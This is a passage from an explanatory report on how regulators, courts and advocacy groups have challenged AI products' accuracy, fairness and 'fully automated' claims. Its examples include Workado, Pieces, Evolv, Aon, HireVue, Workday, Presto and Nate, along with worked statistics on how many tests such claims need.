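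Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of texts. At the rates above, the tool would be about 92% accurate if nine-tenths of the texts were human-written, and about 57% accurate if nine-tenths were AI-generated. A seller that advertises a single accuracy figure should state the mix it tested or give the false positive and false negative rates separately.

The FTC's final order of August 2025 bars Workado from making claims about how well its products detect AI content unless it has "competent and reliable evidence", a standard close to the one in the IntelliVision order. Workado must also keep records that are unusually well suited to machine learning, including the source of the test data, the number of items in each class, and the steps taken to avoid overlap between training and test data. Overlap matters because a model can score well on texts it has already seen but poorly on new ones.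 Workado must also keep any documents explaining why the test data suit the product's expected use. A company would have trouble explaining why research abstracts are a suitable test for a product used on marketing copy.

### Pieces used its own scale of severity

Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. Such software sometimes produces false or misleading statements, called hallucinations. *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<.001%" and "<1 per 100,000".

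The Texas attorney general investigated under the state's law on deceptive trade practices and concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate. In Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), Pieces replied that it had reported its rate accurately, using a system it had spent several years developing to classify errors by severity. It added that the industry had no common system for summaries of hospital stays.

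Pieces had a point about the missing standard. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Gaudet-Blavignac and Lovis, May 2026) still described structured methods for assessing the risks of AI-written clinical summaries as limited. But without a common scale, a hospital cannot know what "severe" means unless the seller explains it. Abridge, another company in the field, publishes a definition. It classifies an unsupported statement as "major" if most clinicians would agree that, left uncorrected, it would probably harm a patient's care or would have a non-trivial chance of causing substantial harm. A company that counted only errors likely to kill someone could report a far lower rate for the same summaries.

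An error rate also depends on whether the company counts errors before or after people check the software's work. In an August press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) credited its low rate partly to "human-in-the-loop supervision", meaning that people checked some of the software's work. A rate measured after such checks describes the software and its supervisors together, so a hospital would not learn from it how often the software alone makes errors.

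The same release put the rate of severe hallucinations at "less than 0.1%", or 1 in 1,000, which its headline section wrote as "<.001". The "<.001%" in the later advertising looks almost the same but is a hundred times lower. The software may have improved, since the chief executive said at the time that the error rate was falling rapidly, but a hundredfold improvement needs its own evidence. The difference would also matter to patients. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. About 5,400 of them would contain a severe hallucination at a rate just under the 2023 limit, and about 54 at a rate just under the later one.

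The settlement, called an assurance of voluntary compliance, carried no financial penalty. Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, dates the filing to late August 2024 and says that the requirements run through 2029. Whenever Pieces advertises a metric for its generative AI during that period, it must either explain what the metric means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. WilmerHale also lists what Pieces must tell customers, including the known or reasonably knowable limitations of its products and the risks to patients from inaccurate output.

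An auditor could confirm an error rate under the company's own definition of "severe", but a hospital that saw only the rate would still not know which errors that definition left out.

### Evolv's detection rate depended on the setting

According to the FTC, Evolv Technologies claimed that its Express walk-through weapons scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items, work faster and more accurately than metal detectors, and cut labor costs by 70%. More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners.

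The FTC alleged that in October 2022 a student brought a seven-inch knife into a school past an Evolv scanner, and that the knife was later used in a stabbing there. Officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. In 2023, Evolv introduced another setting to catch more knives, but acknowledged that the setting would still miss some, cause more false alarms and possibly require more staff.

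As with the threshold in face matching, a scanner set to be more sensitive catches more weapons but also stops more people with laptops. A seller could truthfully report a high detection rate at one setting and a low false alarm rate at another, even though neither setting would give a school both. To support a claim that the scanner finds weapons and ignores harmless items, the seller has to measure both rates at the same setting.

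The second part of the case concerned a testing report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, which Evolv had cited as validation by a "fully independent third party". In a statement supporting the case, Ferguson summarized the allegation that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* describes two versions of the report. The 25-page version that Evolv released showed the scanner performing relatively well. A 52-page version, which became public by mistake, showed that the scanner had detected most guns but missed two very small handguns, and had caught only 58% of knives.

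Evolv replied that the FTC had challenged only some of its past marketing, not the "core efficacy" of its products. That may be true, but it is a weak defense against a charge of deception, because a scanner can be useful and still fall well short of detecting all weapons. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), requires competent and reliable evidence for future claims about weapons detection, false alarms and the results of any test.

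Results from ordinary use can show how often a weapons scanner's alarms are false, but not how many weapons it misses, because staff normally search only the people who set off an alarm. The digital rights group EFF reports that a trial of Evolv scanners in the New York subway produced 118 false positives in 2,749 scans, and that the searches found 12 knives and no guns. If every knife came from an alarm, about 9% of the alarms were correct. To measure how many weapons the scanners miss, testers have to send known weapons through them.

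### How many tests a low error rate needs

Suppose a company tests its product n times and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to about 5% when np equals 3. Finding no failures in n tests therefore supports the claim that the failure rate is below 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

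For a claim of "fewer than 1 in 100,000", 3/n has to equal 1/100,000, so n is 300,000. The law does not prescribe 95% confidence, but it is a common convention, and an expert witness would probably start with it.

Somebody also has to decide whether each result is a failure. For a hospital summary, this means comparing it with the patient's record. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* reports a study in which a well-trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label the errors in one summary. At that speed, the work would be:

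| Claimed failure rate | Tests needed, with no failures | Clinician time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 hours |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 hours |

The last figure is about 230 years of full-time work. Looking only for severe errors might be quicker, and software could do some of the screening. The researchers in that study tried an automated detector, which tended to overestimate the number of hallucinations. Overestimates are tolerable if a clinician checks each flagged summary, but nobody would count the errors that the detector misses. So to support a rate of 1 in 100,000 this way, the company would also have to prove how rarely its detector misses severe errors.

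Even 300,000 tests may be too few for a company whose claim is true. If it advertises a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and its real rate is 1 in 200,000, it has only about a 22% chance of passing all 300,000. After one failure, it would need a total of about 474,000 tests with no other failures to support the same claim. A seller can improve its chances of proving its figure by planning a larger test or advertising a higher failure rate.

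The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent, and tests of real products often are not. When Pieces announced its first million summaries, they covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 summaries each. If the software misreads an allergy in a patient's file, it may repeat the mistake in every summary about that patient. If all of a patient's summaries were right or wrong together, the million summaries would count as only 72,000 tests, and finding no errors would support an error rate below 1 in 24,000. Face matching has a similar problem. Photos of 1,000 people can make 499,500 pairs, but each face appears in 999 of them, so one unusual face can affect many results.

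Workado tested on research abstracts, and adding more of them would not have measured accuracy on blog posts. Sample size had little to do with the problem, since about 2,600 independent tests are enough to measure an accuracy of 98.3% to within half a percentage point.

### Comparing the error rates of two groups

A claim that a product works equally well for two groups can need more tests than a claim about its overall accuracy. Suppose a face scanner fails to recognize about 1% of its legitimate users, and the seller wants to show that the rates for women and men differ by no more than 0.2 percentage points. With n independent tests per group and an error rate p near 1% in both, the 95% margin of error for the difference is:

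margin = 1.96 × √[2p(1 − p) / n]

If the error rate is 1% and the margin is 0.2 percentage points, each group needs about 19,000 tests. Halving the margin to 0.1 percentage points would take four times as many.

Even 19,000 tests per group are enough only if the measured rates are almost identical. If they differ by 0.1 points, which can easily happen by chance, the true gap could be as large as 0.3 points. For an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of more than 0.2 points when the true rates are equal, the seller needs about 52,000 tests per group.

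Small audits can therefore make a product look fairer than it is. With 1,000 tests per group, the margin of error on the difference between groups is almost 0.9 percentage points. If one group had an error rate of 0.7% and the other 1.3%, nearly twice as high, the audit would often find "no statistically significant difference". An advertisement saying the product "performs equally for men and women" would claim much more than the audit had shown. No finite number of tests can prove that the difference is exactly zero, which is another reason to avoid the word "zero" in advertising.

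### What a large sample can miss

These calculations account only for chance in which cases are sampled. They assume that the test cases resemble those the product will handle in use, and Workado's did not. When they differ, even a precise error rate from the test may not apply to customers' use. The error rate also depends on how a failure is defined. If Pieces had moved some errors from "severe" to a lower category, its severe hallucination rate would have fallen without any change in the software.

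A test result can go out of date when a company retrains its model, and perhaps when it builds its technology into another product, as Smarter Technologies announced it would do with Pieces' software after buying the company. An AI-text detector can become less accurate even if its code stays the same, because people start using new writing models whose output it wasn't trained on. The Workado order addresses this by requiring the company to have its evidence when it first makes a claim and each time it repeats it, and by requiring that evidence to be sufficient in "timeliness" as well as quality and quantity. The Evolv order mentions only quality and quantity.

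Some users try to make a product fail. Workado encouraged this by advertising on its website that a "pro version" of its detector could turn AI text into "undetectable AI content". A test on ordinary AI text shows little about text that somebody has rewritten to escape detection. The rule of three does not apply, because an attacker does not pick cases at random. A student who discovers that one kind of knife gets past the scanner can bring it every day and tell friends. To support a claim about resistance to attack, a company has to let skilled people try to defeat the product and report how much time and access they had. Even if they fail, the result shows only that those people did not find a way through.

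### Who can run the tests

The seller knows the product best and can usually test it most cheaply, but it has a reason to choose a test that makes the product look good. The FTC could use NIST's results against IntelliVision and the students' published results against Workado, so in both cases somebody other than the seller had already done much of the testing. Medical summaries are harder for outsiders to test because patients' records are private. A vendor can share them with an auditor only if the hospitals and privacy law allow it.

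When the FTC invited comments on the Workado settlement, two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked it to require third-party testing of the company's detector. The FTC agreed that independent testing can be valuable but refused, because it thought the ban on unsupported claims and the duty to keep the evidence were enough. This is reasonable for a cheap text detector, though the FTC will probably learn of a weak test only if it asks for the records. Outside testing is not always enough either, as the allegations about Evolv's "fully independent" report show, so a buyer needs to know who designed the test, paid for it and could edit the report.

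Customers can test products in real conditions. For ten weeks in 2025, 11 physicians at a Stanford hospital unit received AI-written discharge summaries for their patients every morning (Stanford University, 2026). epocrates, a medical reference service, quotes the researchers' conclusion that hospitals may be able to use such systems "with minimal safety risk". This trial provides useful evidence, much better than a test on invented patients. But it relied on reports from busy physicians, who may not notice every error. Even if each had reviewed 20 summaries a day, seven days a week, the total would have been 15,400, about a twentieth of the number needed to support a claim of "fewer than 1 in 100,000".

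Evolv likewise said that it had always encouraged customers to test its scanners themselves. Its settlement let certain schools cancel their contracts but excluded those that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, presumably because they had seen how the scanner performed. A month-long pilot can show a school that the scanner stops students with laptops, but it probably won't show how many knives the scanner misses unless the school deliberately tests it with knives.

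## How have hiring, lending and ranking tools sold as fair or objective been challenged?

Employers cannot test hiring software the way a school can test a weapons scanner, by sending known knives through it, because nobody knows which rejected applicants would have done the job well. Employers therefore rely heavily on what the vendor tells them. Advocacy groups have twice asked the FTC to act against vendors of hiring tests.

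### The complaint against Aon

In May 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the FTC to investigate Aon Consulting, which sells online tests for screening job applicants. Aon said it ran more than 30 million assessments a year. The ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* collects dozens of claims from Aon's webpages and fact sheets. Aon called its tests "bias-free" and promised "no adverse impact". It also described talent assessments as "scientifically proven not to have bias for or against any groups of applicants", which is an establishment claim, the kind the FTC found deceptive in POM's juice advertising.

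In employment law, a test has an "adverse impact" if one group passes it at a substantially lower rate than another. Under a common rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, a pass rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. A claim that a tool has "no adverse impact" is therefore easier to check than a claim that it is "bias-free".

The ACLU's best evidence concerned gridChallenge, a game that tests working memory by asking applicants to remember the positions of shapes while doing another task. According to Aon's own technical documentation, Black test-takers scored on average 0.48 standard deviations lower than white test-takers, and Asian, Hispanic and multiracial test-takers scored 0.35 to 0.38 lower.

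An average gap does not by itself show how many people fail, since each employer chooses its own passing score. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a gap of 0.48 has these effects:

| White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 32% | 0.63 |
| 20% | 9% | 0.47 |

An employer could stay within the four-fifths rule if it used gridChallenge only to drop the lowest scorers, but not if it was more selective. Selective use is realistic, since Aon's marketing featured a company that used an assessment to screen out 62% of its applicants. Employers may also combine gridChallenge with other tests, which could narrow or widen the gap. Aon could have defended a claim limited to a particular passing score, but it made its claim without conditions.

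The ACLU's evidence about disability was less direct, because it had no figures on how many autistic applicants passed. ADEPT-15, a personality test, makes applicants choose between pairs of statements and scores them on 15 traits. The ACLU's client, an autistic job applicant, remembered the statement "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face." The ACLU compared this and other statements with very similar ones from questionnaires that clinicians use to screen for autism. It also cited a 2019 meta-analysis that linked autism to lower or higher scores on the personality traits that underlie much of ADEPT-15.

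That gap is also a problem for Aon, which needed evidence for its claim that it had designed ADEPT-15 "from the ground up" to have minimal differences by disability status, among other things. The ACLU found only one step aimed at disability in 166 pages of technical documentation. Outside attorneys had reviewed the test's statements, and the examples of their changes involved words such as "seeing" and "hearing".

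In a blog post, Aon told employers not to invest in a test with a reliability below 0.7, on a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent results. In Aon's own documentation, ten of ADEPT-15's 15 traits scored below 0.7 when the same people took the test twice, two weeks apart. The lowest score, 0.44, was for "Awareness", one of the traits that overlap most with the autism questionnaires.

The case against the third product, vidAssess-AI, was the weakest. The tool transcribes recorded interviews and scores the applicant's words on the ADEPT-15 traits. Researchers found in 2020 that an IBM speech recognition system made about twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white ones, and Aon used an IBM service. But the ACLU did not know whether Aon's version was the same one the researchers tested, or how much transcription errors changed applicants' scores.

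Aon told Legal Dive that its tests follow industry best practices and the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal job discrimination agency, and that clients use them alongside other screening. American law permits a test with an adverse impact if the employer can show it is job-related and necessary for the business. Aon's tests could therefore comply with every guideline even if its promise of "no adverse impact" was false, so its response does not rebut the charge of deception.

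The FTC has apparently never announced a case against Aon. It does not have to answer complaints from outside groups and usually investigates in private, so it may have investigated Aon without saying so. The ACLU had also filed discrimination charges with the EEOC in late 2023. According to the ACLU, Aon later disabled the link to the webpage that had carried the technical documentation. Without that documentation, the ACLU would have had little more than the advertisements to work with.

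### What HireVue changed

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had filed a similar complaint in November 2019 about HireVue, whose software scored recorded video interviews. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, HireVue marketed its tools as a way to eliminate bias in hiring. The company built its models from data on an employer's top performers, a method that can repeat whatever preferences produced that group.

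EPIC based its deception charge on a narrower statement, HireVue's claim that it did not use facial recognition. Facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score. HireVue argued that its software did not try to identify anyone, while EPIC relied on a broader FTC definition that includes software for reading expressions. Targeting this claim was shrewd because, although the two sides disagreed about what "facial recognition" meant, establishing what the software did didn't require data on thousands of applicants.

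Here too the FTC apparently announced no case, but the product changed. Maurer (2021) reports that HireVue discontinued facial analysis in March 2020 and announced this the following January. HireVue (2021) said it had removed the feature from all new assessments. According to an article reposted by Low (2021), some older assessments still scored faces that January, and HireVue was removing the feature from them as they came up for review. HireVue credited its own research, which had found that video added little once its analysis of language improved. EPIC (2021) pointed out that the announcement came about a year after its complaint, and that HireVue had acknowledged the public outcry and said the technology "wasn't worth the concern". Both explanations may be true, since a company can more easily give up a criticized feature once it is no longer useful.

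HireVue's new assessments no longer scored applicants' faces, but the company continued to analyze their speech, intonation and behavior, which EPIC thought carried similar risks. The IntelliVision order, by comparison, restricts the company's claims but does not require it to change its software.

### Rankings for sale

Regulators have had more success against websites that sold their rankings. LendEDU compared student loans, personal loans and credit cards, and told consumers that its information was "objective", "accurate" and "unbiased". According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Shop Tutors, Inc, d/b/a LendEDU*, the company allegedly gave higher rankings and ratings to companies that paid for placement. Mondaq reports that the FTC found emails between LendEDU's employees and advertisers showing that an advertiser's rank depended on how much it paid per click. The FTC also alleged that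 employees, relatives and friends had posted fake positive reviews of the site.

LendEDU settled with the FTC for $350,000 in 2020. The final order, described in *FTC Finalizes Settlement in LendEDU Case*, bars the company and its operators from misrepresenting the objectivity of rankings or the influence of payment on any content. LendEDU can still sell placement if it does not mislead readers about it.

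Trivago, which compares hotel prices from different booking sites, fought a similar case in court. Its television advertisements in Australia promised to help people find the best price, and its website displayed one offer for each hotel most prominently. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the national consumer regulator, sued. In January 2020 Justice Mark Moshinsky of the Federal Court found that Trivago had misled consumers into believing that the site was an impartial comparison that would quickly show them the cheapest offer. Booking sites paid Trivago for each click, and the amount they paid weighed heavily in the algorithm that chose the top offer. According to Trivago's data, a cheaper offer was available in 66.8% of listings. Trivago lost its appeal that November, and in April 2022 the court ordered it to pay a penalty of A$44.7 million.

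Hidden payment is easier to prove than statistical bias because it leaves records, such as contracts, invoices and emails, and a few of them can be enough. There is also less disagreement about what "unbiased" means. Buyers may reasonably disagree about whether an unbiased test has equal error rates or equally reliable scores, but hardly anyone would call a ranking "unbiased" if advertisers could buy places in it.

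An investigator with access to the ranking software can also change what an advertiser pays, leave everything else alone, and see whether the advertiser's rank changes. The effect of an applicant's race is harder to test this way. A tester can put a different name on the same résumé, and Gerchick and Akselrod (2024), in *The Critical Role of Research in the Fight for Algorithmic Accountability*, recommend adapting such matched tests to hiring software. But changing the name doesn't change other details that race and disability may affect, such as where someone studied, how long they were out of work and how they answer a personality test.

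Trivago's case needed more analysis than LendEDU's because payment was only one of several factors in the algorithm, and the court heard expert evidence about how the algorithm worked. But the court also had an obvious standard of comparison, the lower price. Hiring has no such standard because a court cannot look up which applicant would have been the better employee, so it must compare results across large groups.

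### Audits as advertising

Vendors of hiring tools often answer doubts about bias by commissioning an audit. HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy, partly to build trust, a company representative told HR Brew (*What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean*, 2022). HireVue quoted the auditors' conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" in the press release that announced the change to facial analysis.

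ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers HireVue's pre-built assessments for campus and early-career hiring, a narrower scope than that sentence suggests. HireVue disclosed this in the release, calling the audited assessment "a representative use case", but it sold many other assessments, including ones it built for individual employers. The article that Low reposted accused the company of misrepresenting the audit. The audit could support a claim about the assessments ORCAA examined. To make the same claim about a model built on another employer's top performers, HireVue would need evidence that the results also apply to that model.

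Researchers writing for Brookings, a think tank, surveyed the public statements of 18 vendors of hiring assessments and found that they rarely disclosed how they tried to avoid bias. An audit can provide this information, but the vendor usually pays for it and decides how much to publish. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early audits of hiring software and the incentives behind them, and concluded that auditing will not produce accountability without standards and regulatory oversight.

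Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools each year for differences by sex and race. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no passing mark, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool. It also does not require auditors to examine disability or age. An audit of ADEPT-15 could therefore meet every requirement of the law without addressing the ACLU's main objection to the tool.

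For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median and divides each share by the highest one. This can hide a larger gap among top scorers. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-curve scores whose averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations. The lower group's rate of scoring above the median is 85% of the higher group's, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But if an employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, the lower group's selection rate falls to about 70% of the higher group's. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 85% figure to this employer, even though the employer's own selections would fail the four-fifths rule.

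Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Many applicants do not state their race, and audits leave them out of the comparison. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 400 applicants known to be white (25%) and 44 of 200 known to be Black (22%), a ratio of 0.88. Another 400 applicants did not state their race. If they are 200 white applicants, of whom the tool selected 50, and 200 Black applicants, of whom it selected 30, the true ratio is 0.74.

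Few employers seem to publish any audit. In 2024 Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. This gives an employer with a bad audit a reason to decide that its tool does not qualify.

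Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that violations can cost up to $1,500 a day and that the state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies that the city had already checked and found at least 17 possible cases of noncompliance, while the city had found one.

A buyer can learn something from a published audit, but the few published audits probably don't cover a representative sample of the tools in use, because companies with good results are more likely to publish their audits and to advertise that they did.

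### Suing over outcomes

A plaintiff can sue for discrimination without showing that anyone made a false statement. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to manage applications. Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and had not been hired for any. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

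In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin held in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* that a software vendor can be liable as an agent of the employers that delegate part of their hiring to it (Lin, 2024). She dismissed the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate but allowed the central claims of disparate impact, which concern discriminatory effects, to go ahead.

Deception law and discrimination law can lead to different results for the same tool. Workday told HR Dive (2026) that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics" such as race and age. Software could still pick up on Mobley's race, sex and approximate age without having a field for any of them, because his résumé says that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college. If Workday's statement is accurate and its software nonetheless ranked such résumés lower, the FTC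 might struggle to show that the statement was deceptive, but rejected applicants could still win a discrimination case. They would have to show that the tool caused a substantial disparity, and Workday would then have to justify the tool as job-related.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's software has discriminated against anyone. The case has instead grown through preliminary rulings:

- In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age discrimination claim, after finding, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) explains, that Mobley had met the low bar for this step.
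- In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that federal law does not protect job applicants, as opposed to employees, from age-related disparate impact.
- In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, note that these could reach applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California.

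More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up this group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for even larger classes, which Workday says could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also argues that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyze age, because the data did not include it. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

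Workday also says that the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is limited evidence against the plaintiffs, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will report mostly rejections from every employer, whether or not the software makes rejection more likely. A useful comparison would need the hiring rates of all applicants, by age, with and without each feature. Without such data, though, the plaintiffs may have trouble proving causation.

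Federal agencies have become less likely to bring disparate-impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give such enforcement a low priority, but private plaintiffs can still sue.

### What the rejected applicant gets

A successful deception case against Aon would have helped rejected applicants only indirectly, if employers stopped buying the tests or Aon improved them. Any refunds would have gone to employers. The ACLU also asked the FTC to treat the sale of discriminatory tests as an unfair practice, a separate charge under Section 5 that can be based on injuries to applicants, and to halt sales until Aon fixed the tests. The current FTC is unlikely to take either step, since it has dropped theories that treat an AI tool itself as the problem.

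Aon made one of its claims directly to applicants, in a guide for test-takers that said there was "no possibility of bias" in the online test. The guide mentioned special arrangements for people with disabilities but discussed only physical disabilities, such as poor eyesight. The ACLU argued that an autistic applicant who believed the guide might not realize they needed to ask for an alternative. That applicant would be the person deceived, and the claim would be material because it affected whether they asked.

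New York's audit law gives applicants a notice and perhaps a published ratio, but the penalties go to the city. A discrimination suit can get an applicant much more, including back pay and a court order to change the hiring process, though federal law generally does not allow damages for emotional distress in disparate-impact cases about race, sex or disability.

To sue, applicants first have to discover that they have a case. Gerchick and Akselrod, who work for the ACLU, point out that applicants generally do not know when an employer uses an automated tool, let alone whether it discriminates. Even the people who have joined Mobley's suit may have to prove that Workday's AI features scored them. The FTC could challenge an unsupported marketing claim without identifying any rejected applicants.

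The advertising may still help applicants in court. In his complaint, Mobley quoted Workday's website, which said its software could "reduce time to hire by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". ("Dispositioning" is human-resources jargon for deciding the outcome of an application.) Workday now tells the court that it is a software vendor and made none of the hiring decisions, but Mobley's lawyers can use the website's claim to argue otherwise.

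## What happens when AI sold as fully automated depends on people?

"Fully automated" can mean at least three things: that nobody does the work behind the scenes, that the user does not have to supervise the product, or that the product does the job as well as a professional. A product can be fully automated in one sense but not another. No hidden employee steers a customer's Tesla, for example, but the customer still has to watch the road.

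### People behind the product

Presto Automation, a California company, sold restaurants Presto Voice, a product that takes spoken orders at the drive-through. In five registration statements filed between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto told investors that the product "eliminat[es] human order taking". According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's settled order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), Presto's own technology could not take orders alone. Software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to an off-site worker, usually in the Philippines or India. The worker entered the order, and software read a confirmation to the customer.

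Presto's original version needed a worker for every order. The company began testing a more advanced version in June 2023, but workers still had to enter about 70% of orders.

In January 2023 Presto also told investors that Presto Voice had consistently achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%. The company counted an intervention only when the restaurant's own staff stepped in, so the remote workers did not affect the rate. If a restaurant got 1,000 orders in a week, its staff stepped in on 50, and remote workers typed in all 1,000, the non-intervention rate would be 95% by Presto's definition but zero by the ordinary meaning of the words. In December 2023 Presto disclosed that its average rate, even by its own definition, was 85%, and that only certain restaurants reached 95%.

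One Presto executive warned colleagues in October 2022 not to quote an "automation rate" to customers, because it implied that nobody supervised the system. Another objected in January 2023 that Presto was citing accuracy above 95% to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its statements only after it learned that the SEC was investigating.

The company settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to commit no further violations but, after considering its financial condition, imposed no fine. Nasdaq had suspended trading in its shares five months earlier.

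The allegations about the shopping app Nate are more serious. Albert Saniger founded the company in 2018. He promised that shoppers could buy from any online store with a single tap, and that AI would choose the right size, fill in the shipping and payment details and confirm the purchase. In April 2025 the SEC sued Saniger, and federal prosecutors charged him with securities and wire fraud.

The SEC (2025) alleged that a potential investor asked Saniger in February 2020 how often a human had to get involved. He replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, assuming that Nate's users represented the whole world, and more than 99% of the time for its target audiences. But according to the SEC, contract workers were completing virtually every order by hand. In June 2021, when Nate was finishing a funding round of about $34 million, an employee messaged Saniger to confirm that the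 automation rate was "essentially zero".

| Product and date | What investors heard | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Nate, February 2020 | 93% to 97% success, or above 99% for target audiences | Completed virtually all orders (alleged) |
| Nate, spring 2021 | "Neural networks" carry out purchases | Completed nearly all orders (alleged) |
| Presto's own technology, January 2023 | "Non-intervention" above 95% | Entered every order |
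| Presto's advanced version, from June 2023 | Nothing about remote workers until October 2023 | Entered about 70% of orders |

Saniger also allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to complete test purchases by hand, and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors whose later orders they should process promptly. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York adds in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that he restricted access to an internal dashboard showing the automation rate and called the data a trade secret. Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center worked on purchases.

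Nate shut down in January 2023, after a news article raised doubts about its AI, and investors lost nearly all of their investment. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and is allowed to live in Spain on a $250,000 bond. The account above is therefore the government's version of events.

### Why automation claims are easier to check than bias claims

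Human work leaves records such as log entries, messages and invoices, as does payment for a place in a ranking. With these records, an investigator can check whether a person handled each order without defining fairness, gathering data on thousands of people or judging whether the order was correct.

A small sample can also be enough to test a claim when the gap between claimed and actual automation is as large as the one alleged at Nate. If software had completed 95% of orders alone, the chance that three orders picked at random all needed a person would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Ten such orders in a row would practically rule out the claim.

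Customers and investors usually can't take that sample. An employee of one investor tested Nate by buying something from an online store. The purchase went through, which seemed to confirm that the app worked as Saniger had described, but a buyer can't tell from a completed order whether software or a contractor placed it. Proof is therefore easy mainly for an authority that can demand records, or an employee who already has them.

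Some claims are also harder to classify, because no general rule separates a simple bot from "AI". In late 2021 Nate started using "bots" that could complete purchases on websites engineers had prepared them for. The SEC considers these much less advanced than the AI Saniger had advertised, which seems fair, since he had told investors that bots crash whenever a store changes its design. But a case that depended only on the distinction between bots and AI could turn into an argument between experts.

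The meaning of "human involvement" can also be unclear. A worker who types in every order is plainly involved. It is less clear what to say about one who checks 1% of finished orders to improve the software. A seller can avoid the problem by stating what it counted:

> In May, our software completed 82% of orders without help. Our remote staff entered or corrected 15%, and restaurant employees took over the other 3%.

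Those figures are invented, but any company with decent logs could publish real ones. Presto could have done so, although saying that a person enters every order would have made it hard to market the product as an AI breakthrough.

### What investors need to know

A driver at a Presto restaurant may not care who typed in the order, as long as it is right, but investors do. Software can often handle another million orders at little extra cost, whereas a company that relies on workers must pay them for every order. The SEC argued that a reasonable investor would have used Saniger's description of neural networks to judge how advanced and scalable Nate's technology was.

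Investors may care who owns the technology, even though few drive-through customers would. From November 2021 to September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on speech recognition from a supplier, Hi Auto, but Presto called it "our technology". The SEC found this misleading, even though the supplier's product did take orders at restaurants. In December 2022 an asset manager advised Presto to state prominently that it had only one commercial deployment and no patented technology, and warned that people who discovered this late would be unlikely to invest.

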